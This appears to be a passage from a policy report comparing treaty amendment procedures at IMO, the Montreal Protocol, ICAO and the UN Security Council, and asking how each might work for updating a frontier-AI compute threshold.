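IMO must circulate a proposed SOLAS amendment at least six months before the committee considers it. The parties adopt it by two-thirds of those present and voting, with at least one-third of all parties present. It counts as accepted two years after IMO notifies the parties, unless the committee sets a shorter period of at least one year, and it enters into force six months later. The process takes at least two years, compared with about sixteen months for WHO's health regulations. In the earlier illustration, a new compute threshold would be four times too high after two years.

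An amendment fails if more than one-third of the parties object, a higher bar than the one-fifth that can stop a UN vehicle regulation. It also fails if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. Because shipowners register much of the world fleet in a handful of countries, this second threshold lets a few countries stop an amendment. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40 percent of the tonnage, compared with about 1 percent for the United States, and could stop any amendment if one or two other large registries joined them.

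An AI agreement could copy this rule by counting each country's share of AI computing power instead of its ships. The many states without AI developers could then not impose a rule on the few that have them. But while no country has half of the world's tonnage, the United States probably hosts more than half of the world's AI computing power, so the same formula would give it a veto.

A party that objects to a SOLAS amendment does not have to apply it, even if the amendment enters into force for the others. A party can also give notice that it will delay applying an amendment for up to a year. Shipowners can seldom escape SOLAS by registering a ship in a country that has not joined, because ships call at foreign ports. Parties must not treat such ships more favourably than others, and port inspectors can detain a ship that does not comply.

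IMO normally lets SOLAS amendments enter into force only once every four years, so that shipbuilders do not have to adjust constantly. The next dates are 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2032. If the committee adopts an amendment less than eighteen months before one of these dates, the amendment usually has to wait for the next. A compute threshold that narrowly missed the cut-off would enter into force six years after it was circulated, and would by then be 64 times too high.

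IMO exempts its code on dangerous goods from the four-year cycle and updates it every two years. Governments may also apply a new version before it binds them. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), the changes adopted that May will become compulsory in January 2028, but governments can apply them from January 2027. This arrangement would suit a compute threshold better than the four-year cycle, because willing governments could apply a new threshold a year early.

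### What governments will not change by silence

MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, has a similar procedure for its technical annexes, with a shorter minimum wait. But when the committee adopts an amendment to an annex, it can require express acceptance instead. IMO's founding treaty has no tacit acceptance procedure.

| | SOLAS technical rules | MARPOL annexes | IMO's founding treaty |
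|---|---|---|---|
| Vote needed | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | Two-thirds of the Assembly |
| Effect of silence | Counts as acceptance | Normally counts as acceptance | Does not count as acceptance |
| What stops a change | Objections from more than one-third of parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | Objections from one-third of parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | Failure to reach acceptance by two-thirds of members |
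| Shortest time from adoption to entry into force | 18 months | 16 months | 12 months after two-thirds have accepted |
| Recent example | New ship radio system, 19 months | Emission limits in the North-East Atlantic, 16 months | Larger Council, five years and still waiting |

On 8 December 2021, IMO's Assembly voted for the change in the last column, which would enlarge the Council from 40 members to 52 and lengthen their terms from two years to four. In 2026, i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* still listed these amendments as not in force. According to i-law, an earlier increase in the number of seats took nine years to enter into force, from November 1993 to November 2002. Such an amendment binds every member a year after two-thirds of the members have accepted it, although a member that finds it unacceptable may leave the organization.

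So the same governments that accept changes to the rules on ships' radios by staying silent insist on giving active consent to a change in who runs IMO. SOLAS also excludes some provisions from tacit acceptance, namely its articles and its first chapter, which covers matters such as inspections and certificates. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether a compute threshold could be changed by tacit acceptance. Lowering the threshold could bring many more companies under the treaty, so some governments would want to approve that expressly, even though it looks like a technical detail.

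### A voluntary code for autonomous ships

The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships in May 2026, after nearly a decade of work. It applies to cargo ships, and governments have been free to use it since 1 July 2026. IMO (2026) describes it as a framework of safety goals meant to make these ships as safe as conventional ones. It covers the approval of ships, navigation, cybersecurity, and the onshore centres from which people can control a ship. A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, even when not on board.

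In the trial phase that comes next, governments and companies are to report their experience with the code. IMO plans to begin drafting a binding version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. To make the code binding, the committee would add a chapter to SOLAS, which it can do by tacit acceptance. The rules for AI-controlled ships would then bind nearly every shipping nation, including the United States and China, without any of them ratifying a new treaty.

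The committee could have made the code for autonomous ships compulsory much sooner. At the same session, 125 governments unanimously adopted binding SOLAS amendments on radio and safety equipment, which will enter into force on 1 January 2028 unless enough parties object. The code could have become compulsory on the same date, which was the target in IMO's original plan, but the committee extended the timetable by four years.

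The main reason was lack of experience with autonomous ships. Few are in service, and the trial phase is meant to show which requirements are practical. Some delegations worried that detailed rules would hold back technology that was still changing. Others said that many developing countries lacked the experts and institutions to oversee such ships. The Cook Islands asked what would happen to the many seafarers from poorer countries whose jobs could disappear.

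The legal questions are also difficult. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) found that a late draft defined an autonomous ship as one that operates without human intervention while also requiring human oversight. The paper points out that the UN law of the sea convention defines marine pollution as something humans introduce, which may leave unclear how it applies to a spill caused by software. Coastal states are concerned that an autonomous ship might gather sensitive information as it passes, even if nobody intended it to. The draft resolution urged them to admit ships that comply with the code, but in the committee one government reserved its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

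These doubts matter more under tacit acceptance than under an ordinary treaty. A government can decline to ratify a treaty it is unsure about, but it has to object to a SOLAS amendment before the deadline or accept the rule. This gives it a reason to settle its doubts, or to slow the process down, before the committee votes.

Companies have been less cautious. One Sea, an association of companies that develop autonomous ships, asked for strict deadlines so that the binding code would not be delayed. The trial phase is already late, because the working group ran out of time to design it in May and left the task to the committee's session in December 2026, five months after the code took effect. Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036, the next date in the four-year cycle. IMO's code on dangerous goods took much longer to become compulsory, beginning as a recommendation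 in 1965 and becoming binding only in 2004.

A trial phase is less risky for shipping than it would be for frontier AI, because old and fairly strict rules apply by default during the trial. Autonomous ships still have to comply with SOLAS, whose requirements assume a crew on board, so the country where a ship is registered has to agree to any departure from them. No binding international safety rules of this kind apply to frontier AI, so a voluntary code with a six-year trial would leave developers as free as they are now until the trial ended.

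In the European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), EU governments also argued that the code would not provide sufficient means to assess the reliability of AI in navigation and communication equipment. Such a system might work well in ordinary conditions but fail in extreme weather or near an unfamiliar type of ship. They asked IMO to write performance standards covering matters such as training data, cybersecurity and human oversight.

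They proposed a recommendation, but one that could still take legal effect on ships. National authorities already use IMO's performance standards when they approve navigation equipment under SOLAS. The committee could adopt an AI standard by resolution, and the authorities could apply it through those approvals, without a new SOLAS chapter or a wait until 2032. WHO's rules on health statistics work in a similar way.

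### The Net-Zero Framework

Shipping produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the Marine Environment Protection Committee approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, a new chapter of MARPOL's annex on air pollution. Each year, ships would have to emit less greenhouse gas per unit of energy they use. Owners of ships that missed the targets would pay into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

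IMO first approves a draft, then adopts it at a later meeting. The draft won approval by 63 votes to 16. According to *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025), IMO circulated the text immediately so that parties could adopt it in October, after the required six months. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, expected tacit acceptance to bring the rules into force late in 2027, just in time for the first year of monitoring.

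Opponents focused on the October meeting. The United States threatened tariffs and port fees, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the United States also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the fee. The day before the vote, President Trump called the framework a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". On 17 October, governments voted 57 to 49 to approve a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year.

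Adoption would have required two-thirds of the votes, or 71 if the same 106 countries had taken part. Only 49 voted against the delay, so supporters probably did not have enough votes to adopt the framework, although some countries that wanted more time might have backed it. American pressure was only one cause of the delay. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, EU members with large shipping industries, had threatened to break with the EU's common position, and oil exporters had their own objections. But those interests had existed in April, when the draft passed easily, and the American threats were the most obvious change in the six months between the votes.

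The tonnage threshold was another reason not to press ahead with a narrow win. As The Maritime Executive notes, parties with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the result by objecting in writing. Liberia, the largest registry, was among the opponents.

Even the use of tacit acceptance was in dispute. The Liberian registry's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (LISCR, 2025) reports that when talks stopped, the draft still contained both the usual procedure and an alternative that required two-thirds of the parties, with half of the tonnage, to accept the framework expressly. Under the alternative, opponents could have lost the vote and still blocked the rules by not accepting them.

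In March 2026 the United States asked IMO to end work on the framework. National Law Review (2026) reports that the committee continued the work at its next session, which ended on 1 May, and set up a working group to look for a compromise. At the same session, the committee adopted stricter limits on sulphur and other air pollutants from ships in the North-East Atlantic. These limits, another change to MARPOL's annex on air pollution, will enter into force on 1 September 2027, sixteen months after adoption. With no powerful state trying to stop the rule, the procedure was as fast as MARPOL allows.

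The working group's November meeting ended without an agreed text. Most states that spoke still supported the original design, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), which cites researchers at University College London. IMO had reserved 4 December for reconvening the adjourned session and voting. Instead, the regular committee used that day for its own meeting, and governments put off any decision until 2027.

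IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the choice not to vote, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on guidelines and on how to verify fuels (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because a rule of this kind depends on governments to inspect ships and certify fuel long after the vote. But waiting for unity also gives a determined minority much of the power that the two-thirds rule was meant to deny it.

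Some opponents also raised a legal objection that could make the framework ineligible for tacit acceptance. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations now say mandatory payments fall outside MARPOL's air pollution annex. If that view prevailed, supporters might need a new annex, which would require express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

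To keep the talks going, the committee agreed on a weaker outline that postpones entry into force from 2027 to 2029 and the first year of compliance to 2030. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two sets of targets with a single set that would split at an unspecified later date, and leaves the new targets undecided. Shipowners that miss the targets could invest in emission-cutting projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Tonga warned that the outline only put off the main disputes until the next session.

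Arab News reports that the committee would have to approve the new text in April 2027 before adopting it in October. That schedule is uncertain because the United States still rejects any mandatory carbon price and proposes voluntary rewards instead, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*. If the committee adopts the text in October 2027, it could take effect under MARPOL no earlier than February 2029. That would be almost four years after the first approval, and tacit acceptance would account for only sixteen months of that time.

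IMO has moved much faster on rules that the United States wanted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States pressed for compulsory security measures on ships and in ports. Governments adopted them in December 2002, and they entered into force by tacit acceptance on 1 July 2004, less than nineteen months later.

The United States could have opted out of the Net-Zero Framework, but this would have exempted only ships under its own flag. Foreign ships carry most American seaborne trade, and they would still have had to pay. To avoid the cost, Washington had to stop the rule for everyone, so it pressured governments that might have voted for it. With a frontier AI rule, opting out would protect American developers at home, so the United States would have less need to fight the vote. The rule might then pass more easily, but without covering the companies that matter most.

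## Ozone limits that bind even the outvoted

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has led governments to phase out about 99 percent of the chemicals it lists as harmful to the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Its parties meet every year, and their meeting counts as an Assembly because each of the 198 parties has a vote. The meeting can tighten the limit on a listed chemical without ratification. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, and parties have no period for opting out, unlike under WHO's health regulations.

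### How the parties change a limit

The Protocol restricts how much of each chemical a party may produce and consume, usually as a percentage of its total in an earlier year. A change to one of these limits is known as an adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, a page of the online handbook kept by the treaty's administrators, reproduces the current procedure:

1. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and the parties must base adjustments on these assessments.
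2. The Secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as it also has a majority among the developing countries voting and a majority among the developed ones.
5. The UN Secretary-General notifies the parties, and the adjustment binds all of them six months later unless the decision sets a different date.

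Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured big users such as the United States. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to replace this rule with the two separate majorities. At the same meeting they set up the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals.

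An AI treaty could require separate majorities among countries with frontier developers and among countries without them. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If it had five members, any three could outvote the other two.

A government that loses a vote on ozone can still leave the Protocol on a year's notice. Even if it gave notice on the day of the vote, the adjustment would probably bind it for a few months before its withdrawal took effect. It would then face the Protocol's trade restrictions on non-parties.

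### Adjustments and amendments

The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists fourteen texts, because some meetings adopted separate ones for different groups of chemicals. The table shows changes for developed countries from five of those meetings. Developing countries usually have later deadlines.

| Adopted | What changed | In force | Wait |
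|---|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | CFCs to end by 2000, instead of falling by half | March 1991 | 8 months |
| November 1992 | CFCs to end by 1996 | September 1993 | 10 months |
| December 1995 | Cap on HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs, cut from 3.1 to 2.8 percent of a baseline | August 1996 | 8 months |
| September 1997 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide, to end by 2005 instead of 2010 | June 1998 | 9 months |
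| November 2018 | HCFCs allowed after 2020 for essential uses | June 2019 | 7 months |

The wait is longer than six months because the Secretary-General takes several weeks or months to send the notice. Including the six months for circulating a proposal, an adjustment takes at least thirteen to sixteen months. With that delay, the new compute threshold in the earlier illustration would be 2.2 to 2.5 times too high when it took effect. That is about the same as under WHO's current timetable, but no party could refuse the change.

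In 1987 companies had no ready substitutes for CFCs, and governments agreed only to halve CFC use. The first two rows show that as substitutes appeared, the parties turned the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out and then brought the date forward by four years, without negotiating a new treaty. The 2018 change loosened the rules. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, it let the parties permit further production for uses they agree are essential. An AI body with the same power could raise a compute threshold as easily as lower it, although the Protocol lets any party keep stricter rules of its own.

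Adjustments apply only to chemicals the Protocol already lists. To add a chemical or a new kind of duty, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. For example, the parties added methyl bromide by amendment in 1992, and a 1997 adjustment then moved its phase-out date earlier for countries that had accepted the amendment.

The most recent of the five amendments concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced older chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them in 2009. Seven years later, Russia was still arguing that HFCs were outside the Protocol's mandate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016). The parties nevertheless adopted the amendment by consensus in Kigali, Rwanda, on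 15 October 2016, after negotiating through the night.

The Kigali Amendment needed only twenty ratifications, which it had by November 2017, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. The United States ratified it in October 2022, six years after its adoption. In August 2026 Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). The Secretariat had hoped that every party would ratify by the amendment's tenth anniversary that October. At the parties' November meeting, Iran, which had still not ratified, blamed the delay on American and Israeli attacks on its infrastructure (Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026)).

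Reaching agreement on the amendment took seven of the roughly ten years before it entered into force, so ratification was not the main cause of the delay. But ratification has left the parties unevenly bound for much longer than an adjustment would have.

### A vote that nobody has needed

The Protocol's parties seem never to have adopted an adjustment by outvoting a minority. They held no votes before 2016, according to Grist's *UN Climate Talks Are Built on Consensus. That's Part of the Problem*, and six of the seven meetings that adopted adjustments took place before then. The last, in 2018, also appears to have ended in consensus.

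The voting rule is still useful. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that consensus works only because a vote is possible. A government that knows it could lose has a reason to bargain for a longer deadline or an exemption. The UN climate talks lack that threat. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies blocked a rule on majority voting in 1991, and the parties have had to work by consensus ever since.

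However, the record does not show how a major power would behave if the others outvoted it, so Helfer's worry that governments disobey rules they did not accept remains untested here. The parties may also have been able to agree because costs were falling as companies developed substitutes. Governments racing to build more capable AI models might not find each tightening of the rules cheaper than the last.

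### Why countries joined

Article 4 of the Protocol restricts trade with states that have not joined. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force in January 1989, parties had to stop importing CFCs and the other originally controlled chemicals from these states. Later measures covered exports and products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Parties could exempt a state that had not joined if it showed that it followed the limits.

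A country that stayed out therefore risked losing both its suppliers and its export markets. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat made it worthwhile for countries to join once enough others had done so, and that it was credible because parties lost little by carrying it out. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992. Participation grew from 25 original signatories to every country in the UN system by September 2009, a first for any UN treaty, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

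The effect of the trade measures is hard to separate from that of the funding. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had created the Multilateral Fund. The fund is still a large part of the bargain, and in November 2026 the parties agreed to provide it with $695 million for 2027 to 2029 (VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026)).

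The parties have also used trade measures to encourage countries to ratify amendments. In 1997 they agreed to ban trade in methyl bromide with states not party to the 1992 amendment. The Kigali Amendment has a similar ban for HFCs, which starts on 1 January 2033 according to the treaty text, although the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported 2029. Until the ban starts, countries have less reason to ratify the amendment.

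For AI, the obvious equivalent would be a ban on selling advanced chips to countries outside a treaty. It could put strong pressure on most governments, because few companies make these chips or the machines that produce them. But the ban would work only if the United States joined, because it has great influence over that supply chain. If it stayed out, the parties could refuse to buy American AI services, but their own companies and citizens would lose access to some of the best models. Such a ban would cost far more than the ozone restrictions did, so other governments might doubt that the parties would carry it out.

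### NRDC v. EPA

A vote that binds a state under international law may still not be enforceable in that state's courts. The leading American case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. It concerned exemptions from the methyl bromide ban that took effect for developed countries in 2005.

The Protocol lets the parties permit continued production of methyl bromide for uses they agree are critical, such as growing crops when no good substitute for the chemical exists. The United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and approved 8,942 tons at an extra meeting in March 2004. Of that, 7,659 tons could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also decided that governments should take account of stocks when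 authorizing use.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tons of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because EPA had not reduced that figure to account for the stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the whole American allocation.

The court rejected the claim. It held that decisions the parties make after ratification are not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that carries out the Protocol in the United States, and that federal courts cannot enforce them. The court treated the decisions as political commitments to avoid constitutional problems. If they were law, Congress might have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed governments to change a treaty without the Senate's approval. The court reasoned that if the members of a fuel-saving treaty later agreed on a speed limit of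 45 miles per hour, nobody would regard that limit as American law.

The ruling did not settle the decisions' standing under international law. In *The New International Law-Makers* (2023), the legal scholar Annecoos Wiersema classes such acts as "consensus-based" activity, which takes effect without each state's consent and has no opt-out. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned whether such decisions are really only political commitments. The parties could have used the Protocol's own non-compliance procedure but did not, and the court took this as evidence for its reading.

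Adjustments have a firmer place in American law than the exemption decisions in the case, which both sides agreed were not adjustments. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", so Congress accepted future changes to the limits in advance. The court's concern about delegation might still apply to that clause, because the parties could use it to set limits that Congress had never seen. However, *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 article in the Harvard Law Review, warns that refusing to permit such arrangements could leave the United States unable to deal with pressing global problems.

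Congress has also been cautious about adjustments. After the 1997 change, it told EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later voted for an earlier date, that date would have bound the United States internationally, but the statute would apparently have prevented EPA from applying it.

An AI Assembly's vote would therefore apply to American developers only through American law. Congress could accept later changes to a threshold in advance, as it did for ozone, or legislate after each vote. Legislating after each vote would be safer constitutionally but would bring back much of the delay that direct adoption is meant to avoid.

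### Which AI rules could change by adjustment

An adjustment works best when governments have already agreed on what to measure and only need to change the number. Many parts of an AI rule would fit that description, but others would create new duties, which would more naturally require ratification.

| Change to an AI rule | Ozone equivalent | Likely procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations | Cutting the HCFC cap | Adjustment |
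| Bring forward the date for compliance | Ending methyl bromide five years earlier | Adjustment |
| Give more weight to computation used to refine a model | Revising how much damage a listed chemical does | Adjustment |
| Count a kind of computation not covered before | Adding HFCs | Amendment |
| Require a government licence before training | Requiring licences for trade in the chemicals | Amendment |

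The method in the third row could partly resolve disputes over which computation should count. The Protocol converts different chemicals to a common scale by multiplying the quantity of each by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone it destroys compared with a standard CFC. The parties can revise these potentials by adjustment. An AI treaty could likewise assign separate weights to the computation used for the main training run, for later refinement and for running the model, and let an Assembly change them.

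Drafters could even include kinds of computation that they were not yet ready to regulate. Under the Kigali Amendment, some chemicals with no agreed global warming potential count as zero until the parties add a figure by adjustment. A treaty could likewise assign a weight of zero to the computation used to run AI models and let the Assembly raise it later. Governments would know in advance which activities the Assembly could regulate, but covering a technique that nobody had foreseen would still require an amendment.

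Ozone negotiators were working towards an obvious end point of zero, but governments have not agreed on the right level for a compute threshold. They might therefore be more willing to accept adjustments if the treaty fixed a range. If the threshold started at 10²⁶ and the Assembly could lower it no further than 10²⁴, it would reach that floor in six to seven years at the illustrative rate of halving each year. Going below 10²⁴ would require an amendment.

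## Rules made by councils: civil aviation and the UN Security Council

Every party to the Montreal Protocol has a vote, though the others can outvote it. Two other bodies make rules for states that have no seat on them. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has 36 members and sets safety standards for 193 states. The UN Security Council has 15 members and can impose duties on every member of the United Nations. Small councils can meet often and decide quickly, but most governments have no seat and must rely on others to look after their interests.

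| | ICAO Council | UN Security Council | World Health Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | 36 elected states | 5 permanent and 10 elected states | All members |
| Vote needed | Two-thirds, or 24 | Nine, with no veto | Simple majority for regulations |
| How a state stays out | It reports a difference | It cannot | It rejects the rule within ten months |
| What can stop a rule after the vote | Disapproval by a majority of states | Nothing | Nothing |
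| Usual time from vote to effect | About eight months | None | At least twelve months |

### How ICAO adopts a standard

ICAO's founding treaty is the Chicago Convention of 1944. In Article 37, governments undertake to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable. The same article lets ICAO adopt standards and recommended practices on subjects including air traffic control, pilot licences and the airworthiness of aircraft, as well as other matters of safety and efficiency in air navigation. Governments have duties only under the standards, since the recommended practices are advice. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, in nineteen annexes to the Convention and six sets of procedures.

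Under Article 90, two-thirds of the Council must vote to adopt an annex or an amendment, which then goes to every member state. It becomes effective within three months, or after a longer period if the Council chooses one, unless a majority of the 193 member states (at least 97) disapprove in the meantime. This blocking threshold is much higher than the one-fifth in the vehicle forum or the one-third in shipping. According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, states have never reached it.

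Governments accept this partly because they choose who sits on the Council. The Assembly elects its members every three years and must choose the states that matter most in air transport, those that provide the most facilities for air navigation, and enough others to represent every region. The United States and China have seats, but no state has a permanent seat or a veto. Russia lost its seat in the 2022 election.

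The Council's main advantage over the Assembly is that it holds several sessions a year, while the Assembly normally meets only once every three years. If the Assembly had to approve each standard, a proposal that just missed a session could wait almost three years for the next. Even so, an ordinary proposal takes about two years to reach adoption, according to ICAO's *How long does it take for States to develop and agree*. ICAO then allows about four months before the standard becomes effective and another four before states have to apply it, which brings the total to about 32 months. In the earlier illustration, a compute threshold that took that long to change would be more than six times too high.

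The Council can move faster when a standard refers to a separate manual. The annex on dangerous goods requires states to follow a set of technical instructions, and the Council can change these instructions without the Article 90 procedure. On 22 February 2016, it banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because it was worried about fires. The ban took effect on 1 April, less than six weeks later. In the illustration, a threshold would drift by only about 8 percent in that time. WHO's disease classification and the shipping code on dangerous goods also keep a stable duty separate from details that change often.

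### Reporting a difference

Article 38 lets a state depart from any standard. A government that finds a standard impracticable or considers a different rule necessary must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. If the standard has been amended, the Convention gives the government sixty days from adoption to notify ICAO. ICAO's own timetable sets a later deadline of one month before the standard applies, which is about seven months after adoption.

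This right is broader than the opt-out from WHO's health regulations, because a state can report a difference years later, and no other state has to agree. An AI rule made this way would give the United States and China no lasting assurance that the other would follow it, since either could depart from it at any time.

In aviation, governments hold each other to ICAO's standards. A government may refuse to recognize a foreign aircraft's certificate if the country that issued it applies requirements less strict than ICAO's. The United States also assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards, and the EU bans airlines it considers unsafe. Some proposals for certifying countries on AI would copy the EU's sanction. A government that departs too far from the standards risks losing its airlines' access to large markets.

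States cannot use differences over the high seas. Under Article 12, the rules in force there are those established under the Convention, which the Council has set out in its annex on the rules of the air. Twenty-four governments can therefore change the law on how aircraft fly over nearly half of the planet's surface. States accept this because no country has sovereignty there and two aircraft following different rules might collide. Frontier AI has no equivalent space, because every data center on land is in some state's territory and one in orbit would be under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it.

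### What the audits show

Since 1999, ICAO has audited how governments oversee aviation safety. Auditors ask several hundred standard questions about a country's aviation laws, its inspectors and its procedures for licensing airlines and pilots. In the early 2020s, the average state had put in place roughly 70 percent of what the auditors looked for. The figure measures governments' ability to supervise aviation, not airlines' compliance with the standards. Still, it suggests that much work remains after the Council adopts a standard, even in a field with strong commercial reasons to comply.

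Differences that states do not report are a harder problem. ICAO's published supplements to the annexes separate the states that reported differences, those that reported having none, and those that sent no information. The last list has often been long, and nobody can tell from a state's silence whether it follows the standard. Some states fail to report for practical reasons. An EU decision reproduced by Parlementaire Monitor lists late documents, ICAO's deadlines and the number of differences among the problems. Countries around the world have also missed the dates from which certain standards applied, and a working paper that ICAO published for its Assembly asked the Council to study why.

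A similar rule for frontier AI would depend on accurate reporting by only a few governments, which would be easier to check than 193. But one unreported difference could matter far more. If a government let a developer skip a required test without reporting it, other governments might not find out until something went wrong.

### ICAO's work on AI

ICAO could regulate AI in aircraft or air traffic control under Article 37 as it stands. It has already adapted its rules to aircraft without a pilot on board, though a human still flies them remotely. International Airport Review's *ICAO adopts new standards for remotely piloted aircraft systems* reports that the Council amended 15 of the 19 annexes in a package that included standards for fitting these aircraft into shared airspace.

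Governments have been more cautious about AI in ICAO than in the vehicle forum. In July 2025 Singapore and Thailand, supported by Canada, China and South Korea, submitted *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation* (2025) to that year's ICAO Assembly. It proposed that ICAO survey how the industry uses AI and how authorities supervise it, have its expert panels look for risks, and then write a circular or manual. The sponsors wanted early guidance "without regulatory pressure" and left standards for later, if they proved necessary. They worried about systems whose reasoning is probabilistic or opaque, and about people relying on them too much.

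General-purpose models would be outside ICAO's field unless they were part of aviation. To extend that field, two-thirds of the Assembly would have to vote to amend the Convention, and at least two-thirds of the states would have to ratify the amendment. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) listed an amendment enlarging the Council from 33 to 36 seats as still not in force, ten years after the Assembly had voted for it. The enlargement took effect in 2002.

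### How the Security Council can bind every state

The Security Council's power covers more subjects, and states cannot opt out of its decisions. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out those decisions. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If there is, it can order measures under Article 41 that do not involve armed force, such as cutting off trade or communications. Members' duty to carry out these measures prevails over their obligations under other treaties.

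A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. The ten elected members serve two-year terms, and at least four of them must vote for a decision even if all five permanent members support it.

For most of its history the Council used this power against particular states or in particular conflicts, for example by ordering sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But on 28 September 2001, after the 11 September attacks, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which the United States had drafted. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, deny terrorists safe haven and freeze their assets. The resolution named no country, and the duties had no end date.

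Much of the text came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which only four states had joined by the time of the attacks and was not yet in force. The Security Council made several of the treaty's main duties binding on every UN member in a single evening. It also set up a committee and asked governments to report to it within 90 days. Every member eventually sent a first report, though many were late. The Security Council still adds to this system. In December 2017 it ordered states to develop the ability to collect airline passengers' booking records, and urged ICAO to write a standard for handling them. The ICAO Council adopted the standard in 2020, and it applied from February 2021.

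Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, used the same method against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments had recently learned that a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The existing treaties dealt mainly with what states did, and some governments had not joined them. The resolution gave states three main duties:

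1. They must not help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to obtain these weapons.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using them.
3. They must secure related materials, and control their export and movement across borders.

President George W. Bush had asked for such a resolution in a speech to the General Assembly seven months earlier. In the illustration, a compute threshold that became binding seven months after it was proposed would be about 50 percent too high. None of the assemblies described earlier can make a binding change that quickly.

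### Resolution 1540 in practice

The resolution bound every state on the day of the vote, but states took much longer to put it into practice. They had six months to send a first report to a new committee. By April 2006, two years after the vote, 129 states had reported and 62 had not. By 2016, 176 of the 193 members had reported, and by the early 2020s fewer than ten had not.

The reporting requirement is easy to meet, because a state can report that it has no relevant law. The committee's reviews have found progress in most areas, but also lasting gaps, particularly in controls on biological materials. Many small countries have no weapons industry and few officials who could write export controls. The committee records what laws each state has and, rather than imposing sanctions, tries to match states that want help with states that can give it. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation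 of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study meant to draw lessons for cybersecurity, concentrates on this side of its work, including coordination, training and risk assessment. The Council has extended the committee's mandate several times, most recently until 2032.

Slow action by most states would matter less for frontier AI, since the laws of two countries would cover most developers. But the Council's record shows that it can create a duty in an evening and still wait years for a reluctant or overstretched government to carry it out.

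### Should fifteen states make law for the rest?

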